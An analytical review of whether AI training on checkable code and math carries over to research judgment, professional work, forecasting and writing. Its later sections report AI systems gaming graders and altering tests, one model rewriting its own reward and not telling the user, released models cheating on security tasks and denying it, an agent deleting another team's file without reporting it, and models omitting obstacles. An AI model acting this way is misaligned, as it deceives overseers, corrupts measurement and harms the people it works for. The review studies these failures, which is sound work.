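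Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

The 64% doesn't show that the model chooses better than researchers do, and Anthropic says it isn't a like-for-like comparison. The set includes only moments where the researcher is known to have gone wrong, so it leaves out those where the researcher chose well and the model might have chosen badly. The judging also favours the model, because the judge has seen the researcher's step lead nowhere, while nobody ever tried the model's step.

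The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of a little over 4 points. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the 13-point difference would be about twice its standard error, which suggests real improvement but leaves its size unclear. No program scores this skill, but a company could train it directly on old sessions whose outcomes are already known, so the improvement need not have come from practice on code.

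Results differ greatly on the checkable part of research. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

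### A research project with a score attached

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The research question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Several Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found.

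The project had a clear measure of success. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. A method's result is the share of that gap it recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that scores 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as many hours, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents achieved more per hour.

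The agents designed every experiment, which is more than earlier systems could do. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which let the agents work on a research question by trying something and checking the score. These conditions are close to ideal for improving an answer bit by bit. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* is about research for which nobody can supply such a score.

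The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, so some of what the agents found must have been specific to the small set-up in which they were scored. Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge has a similar defect, because its score also covers only part of what people wanted. A reviewer could see the problem in the code in minutes, but Anthropic needed a further experiment on larger models to find it in the research.

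### One curve or two

Anthropic argues that the distinction between checkable and uncheckable skills hasn't slowed progress so far. It says that every ability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has "followed the same curve", and that the curve hasn't bent. It suggests that models may fail at research taste for a while and then get good at it, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It also concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose which problems to work on.

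The philosopher Toby Ord objects that skills which are hard to verify follow a lower curve. The two positions are compatible if "same" refers only to the shape. Suppose the time horizon on checkable work doubles every d months, and the horizon on hard-to-verify work is r times shorter but doubles just as fast. Then the second curve is a delayed copy of the first, and the delay is

delay = d × log₂(r)

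If time horizons on hard-to-verify work are shorter but double at the same rate, every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 12 months and a hundredfold gap means 24. If they double more slowly, the gap grows. For example, with a doubling time of 7.2 months, a tenfold gap would become 32-fold after a year.

There is little evidence on how fast these skills improve relative to each other. Converting Anthropic's own percentages to odds allows a crude comparison. Success on open-ended coding went from 26% to 76% in six months, which multiplies the odds by 9. The next-step win rate went from 51% to 64% in five months, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. Taken at face value, the choice of next steps improved much more slowly. But the first figure is a success rate and the second is a win rate against a fixed opponent. The next-step measure also has a ceiling, which Anthropic estimates using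 an answer from a model that has seen the whole session. Anthropic doesn't offer a common unit for plotting both on a single curve.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives some reason to expect capabilities to improve at different rates. It found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have had the same speedup. It found no such speedup on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models have no external tools, and suggests that developers' recent RL hasn't focused on that kind of set-up. However, the benchmark has only about a year of earlier data, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

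A larger gap appears between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI with horizons on METR's scale extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. By the formula above, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 18 months. If METR's horizons were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, the ratio would still be between 14 and 76 and the delay between 14 and 22 months, so measurement error of that kind can't close the gap. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

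Much of the real work that OpenAI's agents fail at is code, though, which isn't necessarily hard to verify. Part of the gap probably comes from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR's testers are usually new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates are for researchers working in a code base they know well. If a newcomer needed three times as long, OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would count as six to twelve hours on METR's scale. That would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to 11 and leave a delay of about a year. Instructions that assume knowledge of the company, and systems the agent can't freely test, would account for some of the rest.

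Faster research also doesn't show which curve judgment follows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information from the company, and Newsroom America summarises its conclusion as AI possibly doubling the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The pace could double even if models choose experiments badly. Anthropic argues that researchers who set the direction and leave the rest to Claude can each steer far more work than before, whether or not Claude ever develops good taste.

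## Leading models on professional work, forecasting and writing

Outside software and AI research, people grade leading models by comparing their work with a professional's, or their forecasts with what happened. The results range from matching professionals on most tasks to failing nearly all of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has had results at both extremes.

### Professional work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's for the same task and pick the better one or call a tie. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses GPT-5.2's December 2025 score of 70.9%, which counts wins and ties. The top model in OpenAI's updated results reached about 74%.

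The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects from the platform Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when agents fail nearly every project.

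GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the RLI. On both GDPval and the RLI, a model succeeds if its work is at least as good as a professional's, so the pass mark doesn't explain the large gap between GPT-5.2's scores. Task length doesn't seem to explain it either. GDPval tasks take a professional about a day, according to Epoch AI, and RLI projects average 28.9 hours, but agents succeed about as often on long RLI projects as on short ones.

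The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, while many RLI projects need animations or 3D models built in graphical software, which today's agents use badly. Epoch AI also thinks the first RLI runs understated what the models could do. Neither test covers finding out what a client wants, because both give the model a complete brief.

Among the early RLI failures, 45.6% involved amateurish quality, 35.7% incomplete work and 17.6% corrupt or wrongly formatted files, with some projects failing in several ways. Practice on code could help with the last two, since a coding agent also has to finish the job and check that its files open. It is less likely to teach an agent what a good advertisement looks like. If transfer from code caused the recent gains, incomplete work and file errors should have become rarer well before amateurish quality did.

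The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the benchmark's 240 projects (15.8%), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 completed 15 (6.3%). The best agent at the benchmark's release in October 2025 had completed 6. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% in July, before the developers revised it slightly.

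Better models account for only part of this increase. The first agents had at most $30 to spend on each project, while the new ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The new agents also had up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. They worked in a loop with a second agent, which reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much. The critic's reviews served the same purpose as a test suite in coding, which fits Greenblatt's argument that agents do much better when they can check their work along the way.

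### Model judges and strict standards

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a model. This automated judge opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The team set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly.

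GPT-5.5's floor-plan project shows how a judge can go wrong. The agent's bathroom picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. Any study that measures open-ended gains with a model judge, including the chat experiments, has this problem, because the judge's errors can grow as the models improve. Such a judge's ranking of models is more trustworthy than its estimate of the size of a gain.

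The newest models have few published comparisons with professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA that ranks models against one another. The best results on these tests and two newer ones are:

| Test | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts compare the work with a professional's | About 74% wins and ties |
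| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Models compete with one another for an Elo rating | Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 |
| RLI | A reasonable client would accept the work | Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Share of a rubric for tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 65% |
| GDP.pdf | The answer meets every criterion that experts wrote | GPT-6 Astra at 33.2% |

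On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of head-to-head comparisons, so the top three models on GDPval-AA are nearly tied.

The Epoch Automation Reports come closest to the hard-to-verify tasks that matter most for transfer, since they include planning research projects as well as graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the 65% average in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although two of them top its general index of capabilities. A model can evidently earn most of the points on a rubric and still produce work that a colleague has to partly redo.

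Surge AI's GDP.pdf shows how much the scoring rule alone can lower a result. It covers 100 long professional documents and has 1,275 criteria, and an answer must meet all of a task's criteria to pass (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If each document comes with one task, a task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would pass about a third of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes about that share. GDPval's pairwise comparison is less strict, because a flawed answer can still beat a professional's answer that is more flawed.

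### Forecasting

Forecasting is hard to verify only because the answer comes late. Once the event has happened, a program can score the forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the bots. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the score is

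score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

so 0 is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for each season. As a rough translation, the last column shows the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome if the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% |
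|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams are equal. In spring, when they shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have had a real lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

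The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in spring.) When the summer Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

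Luck has a large effect on results over fifty questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. By the formula above, the better forecaster gains about 2.2 points per question on average, but the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 20 points. It would take about 350 such questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. The Cup and the FutureEval comparison are therefore good evidence that bots are now near the top human level, but they don't reliably show who is ahead.

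The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and a bot that only copies the price will do well.

### What scaffolds and past questions contribute

A forecasting bot is a model inside a scaffold, a program that searches the news, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, if the model is suitable. Metaculus also runs simple bots that give each model a single prompt. The best of these placed 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Some of this decline may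 be due to differences in the models, since the best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1, while most of the top outside bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4.

Scaffolds make it hard to credit a tournament result to a model's training, but the simple bots allow a cleaner comparison. Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt, each in a standard version and a version that reasoned more before answering. The version that reasoned more did better for all eight. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version, on a scale that compares bots with one another. Models learned to reason at length largely through RLVR on math and code, so this suggests that a skill from checkable work helps with judgment about politics and business. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may have trained the same models to forecast.

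Developers could train models to forecast fairly easily. They can take questions that were settled after a model's pretraining data ends, hide later news, and reward the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This reward is highest on average when the model reports its honest estimate, and developers don't have to wait for events to happen. However, search results can leak the outcome, and the reward is noisy. A model that gave 90% to an event that didn't happen may have been right to do so, and it takes hundreds of questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Still, questions are easy to collect, and using many of them can average out the noise.

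Good forecasting results show that models can handle uncertain, messy evidence, but not that skills transfer to strategy memos, where no event settles whether the advice was good.

### Persuasion

Researchers can also measure persuasion without an answer key, by counting donations or asking people's opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

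The experiment measured how persuasively models write, not how much training on code improved their persuasive writing. The result can therefore be consistent with the expectation that training on code should help persuasive writing least. Models may have learned to persuade from pretraining, which includes a great deal of argument, advertising and appeals for money, and from training on people's preferences, which rewards replies that people find convincing.

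Skill at persuasion also weakens other evidence about open-ended work. An expert comparing two memos may prefer the more convincing one even when its strategy is worse, so a model that argues better than a debate champion has an advantage unrelated to its judgment. This probably affects GDPval more than the RLI, because graders can more easily overlook a bad conclusion in a well-argued report than missing parts in a well-presented 3D file.

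### Writing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers at a town hall in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He said OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes weeks of user complaints that the prose was harder to read and less fluid than before.

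The same model scored 70.9% on GDPval. Fortune (2025) reported at the model's launch that it did particularly well on professional tasks, coding and math, according to OpenAI's own figures. In one release, then, expert-graded office work and coding improved while writing, by OpenAI's account, got worse. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on code improves a single general skill that carries over to all work. However, GDPval's graders may care more about correct figures than about prose.

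Altman's explanation is consistent with either neglect, where OpenAI spent less effort training the model to write, or negative transfer, where training on reasoning and code made its prose worse. Neglect should leave writing quality roughly unchanged, while negative transfer should lower it. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5 can't show which happened, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model that OpenAI hadn't trained to reason before replying, and its size may explain its better prose.

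Altman's remark and the complaints are also impressions. Users who know which model they are reading may find fault with it because others have. Among the experiments, Amazon's test of its own model comes closest to a blind comparison, but the judges were language models. The model did badly on creative-writing prompts after a long series of mostly verifier-based RL stages.

### Whether scores rise together

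If practice on code and math improved everything, models that score well on one test should tend to score well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how fewer than 20 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive for models from 2019 to 2025.

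Transfer isn't needed to produce such numbers. Newer models are usually larger and better trained in every way, and this alone raises all their scores. Suppose a model's scores on two tests are

coding = s + u and writing = s + v

where s reflects the model's size and age, and u and v are unrelated to s and to each other. If u and v vary equally across models, the correlation between the two scores is

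r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u))

If the variance of s is 2.7 times that of u, the correlation is 2.7/3.7 ≈ 0.73, even though coding practice did not improve writing. If we compare only models from the same few months, and the variance of s is therefore half that of u, the correlation falls to 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures. METR's time-horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

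Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing this common factor. It analyses 39 benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weight to tests of agents working with computers and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest math. Anthropic's models score highest on the second component, hence the name "Claudiness".

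The analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math without extra work. Even in the deep world, skills might not transfer from training with verifiers, because the underlying ability could come entirely from larger pretraining.

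Comparing models of about the same age removes much of the common factor, and their rankings then differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's math index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The top model therefore differs between math and code, the two subjects where the controlled experiments found the most transfer.

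OpenAI's next model is more informative because its judged scores rose while its score as a coding agent didn't change. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and took first place in a test where people rate interactive 3D scenes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that it also led their benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, despite being weak at software engineering.

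GPT-5.2 improved at coding while its writing got worse, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved at professional work while its coding stayed the same. Companies that choose which skills to focus on for each release would produce this pattern even if some coding skills transferred, because the gains from direct training on documents or legal work would hide a modest gain from coding training.

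## Degraded behaviour outside the training tasks

GPT-5.2's prose may have suffered only from neglect, but some training makes models worse at other tasks. Models that imitated worked math solutions forgot unrelated skills, and agents trained in one simulated world often got worse in others. Rewarding only the result, as a verifier does, may also teach a model to guess when it doesn't know, stick to one way of working, or fool the verifier. These habits matter for open-ended work if they spread beyond the training tasks.

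### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a verifier gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is 1%.

Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs w points and the model is right with probability p, guessing earns p − w(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

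p > w / (1 + w)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

A lawyer who wants a case citation might prefer the last row, while someone collecting ideas might prefer the first. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring always uses the first row.

Agents have the same incentive. An agent that can't find the bug gets a reward of 0 if it reports that it failed, and 1 if it submits a low-confidence patch that happens to pass.

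### Invented answers after math training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this incentive changes how models answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by RL on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. These included 600 math word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all the aliens are) and 246 competition problems that the team had altered. The team prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

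All four models declined to answer unanswerable problems less often after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In another example, a number is erased from a series of consecutive numbers, and the model has to find it from the average of the rest. The problem was made unanswerable by removing the statement that the series starts at 1. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

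To fix this, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. On these, a model earned 1 point for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The table shows how often each model then abstained.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary RL | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary RL | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
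|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the models therefore learned to abstain on factual questions after training only on math. This habit is useful, but the factual test can't show how selectively the models abstain. All five of the team's tests with answerable questions were in math, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question on the factual test would have scored 100%.

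The fix also had a cost. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed the same for three models and fell by 3 points for Llama, but all four lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems. The scoring rule suggests why. Let u be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a question is unanswerable, and p its chance of solving the question if it isn't. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average, and "I don't know" earns u, so abstaining is better when

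u > p / (1 + p)

If the model would solve a problem 70% of the time, it should abstain only when it is more than 41% sure that something is missing. If it would solve the problem 5% of the time, that threshold drops below 5%. Since 10% of training questions are unanswerable, abstaining on such a hard problem gives a higher expected reward even if nothing looks wrong with it. When half the questions are unanswerable, the same is true of any problem where the model sees no evidence either way. Accuracy did fall further as the share of unanswerable questions grew. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from about 55% with none to 45% when they made up half the training set.

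A reply counts as abstaining only if it contains the exact phrase in the required format, so a model that pointed out the missing information and then gave a conditional answer would count as having invented one. The training data also had faults. Two members of the team reviewed a sample of the altered problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes correct. But the measure and prompts were the same before and after RL, so the drop is probably real for models of this size.

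OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini showed a similar problem in early 2025, and Shi and colleagues cite their system card as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models that answer directly. However, o3 and o4-mini are now several generations old, and they differed from the direct-answering models in more than their RL training. Figures for newer models can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had published GPT-6 Astra's scores as the maximum at any effort setting, and two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the system card didn't always explain the tests properly. Readers can't tell from a maximum how often a model invents answers at the setting a user chooses.

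### Fewer approaches, and instructions that cost points

RL can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries. In a simplified picture, each round of training multiplies the probability of every approach by its success rate and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often, and one works 80% of the time and the other 70%. After 10 rounds, the model uses the better approach in 79% of attempts. After 30 rounds, it does so in 98%, although its accuracy has risen only from 75% to about 80%.

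This matches the training run by Chen and colleagues, in which the last 15 passes through the data barely improved first-try accuracy but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Losing a second way to solve a math problem matters little if the first way works, but a similar loss of variety would hurt a research team that wants many different ideas. However, the evidence for narrowing comes mainly from math, and math training may not reduce the variety of a model's research ideas.

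The evidence on following instructions is mixed. Huan and colleagues found that RL on math left a model's score on explicit instructions almost unchanged, while training it to imitate long solutions lowered the score by 27 points. In the hallucination experiment, however, prompts told models to reply "I don't know" when appropriate, and models followed this instruction less after RL. This may be because following it never earned reward in ordinary training. If so, RL would weaken instruction following mostly where obeying reduces reward.

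In an extreme example, a user asked a model from one of OpenAI's training runs for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### How cheating takes hold in training

An agent can hack a reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs, altering the tests, or looking up the expected answers. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a version of looking up answers "solution contamination", meaning that an agent solves a test using information it wouldn't have in the real setting.

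The same simplified picture of RL shows how a rare trick can take over. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass at a fixed rate. The share of attempts that cheat then grows as follows:

| Rounds of training | Honest attempts pass 90% of the time | Honest attempts pass 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 81% |
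| 10 | 2.8% | over 99% |

Cheating spreads fastest on the tasks the model finds hardest, which are also the tasks developers most want it to learn from. The model also gets better at solving tasks honestly during training, which slows the spread of cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) studied cheating in a test environment that records separately whether each attempt passes the tests and whether its math is correct. An attempt that passes with wrong math counts as cheating. Models could accidentally learn to cheat during SFT when just 1% of the example responses contained cheating. The habit then resurfaced during RL, which strengthened it and spread it beyond the original subject.

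This result matters for training that starts by imitating a stronger model, as Surge AI's did. Surge filtered the stronger model's attempts by score, which can't remove successful cheating, because it scores well. There is no evidence that Surge's data contained cheating, but if 1% of its 3,000 attempts did, that would be only 30 attempts.

An older Anthropic study tested whether mild reward gaming leads to more serious cheating. It trained models in a series of environments, each with an opportunity to cheat, and the cheating became more serious along the way. One model changed its own training reward so that it was always a perfect 100, and didn't tell the user. The environments were designed to invite cheating, so the study shows that this behaviour is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

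### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that has learned one trick may just repeat it, but one that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could misbehave in many settings, including ones where it practised no tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure this wider tendency.

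Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough, because it can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The team therefore changed the belief. They trained two copies of one model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the Python language) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the team calculated

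grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be +50 points, which means the model follows the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused RL run without safety training. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have widened every gap, so the growth seems specific to graders.

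The late version's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The grader preferences described in the invented documents had far more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. This kind of honesty might not carry over to open-ended work, where there is often no grader.

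Højmark and colleagues checked their method on two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap for comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The one based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less strongly, changed far less. Training a model to cheat therefore doesn't automatically give it a general interest in graders. The o3 result also comes from one run of an old model, and it doesn't separate the effect of program-scored tasks from the effect of other rewards in the run.

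### How often released models cheat

Safety training and other later stages can reduce these habits before release, but they don't remove them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited as cheating. No prompt told the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A language model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some, so the institute regards its counts as lower bounds.

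Agents also cheat in research. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 review about 1,600 records of research agents working on ten alignment problems and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). The company had earlier learned that Claude could fetch the test's answers from a remote server and report only its most favourable results. Selective reporting doesn't require a test suite, and a person reading a strategy memo or a research plan would find it at least as hard to spot.

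The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, compares 20 models on the same tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the rates in the table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

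| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. With five repeats per variant, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may come from only one or two runs, but the difference between 4% and 60% is too large to be due to chance.

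Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared storage area, and the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. No score was at stake within the task, so the deletion is closer to the carelessness people worry about in office work than to a trick learned from a test suite.

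### Leaving out the bad news

The model with the lowest cheating rate sometimes fails to report obstacles that block its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

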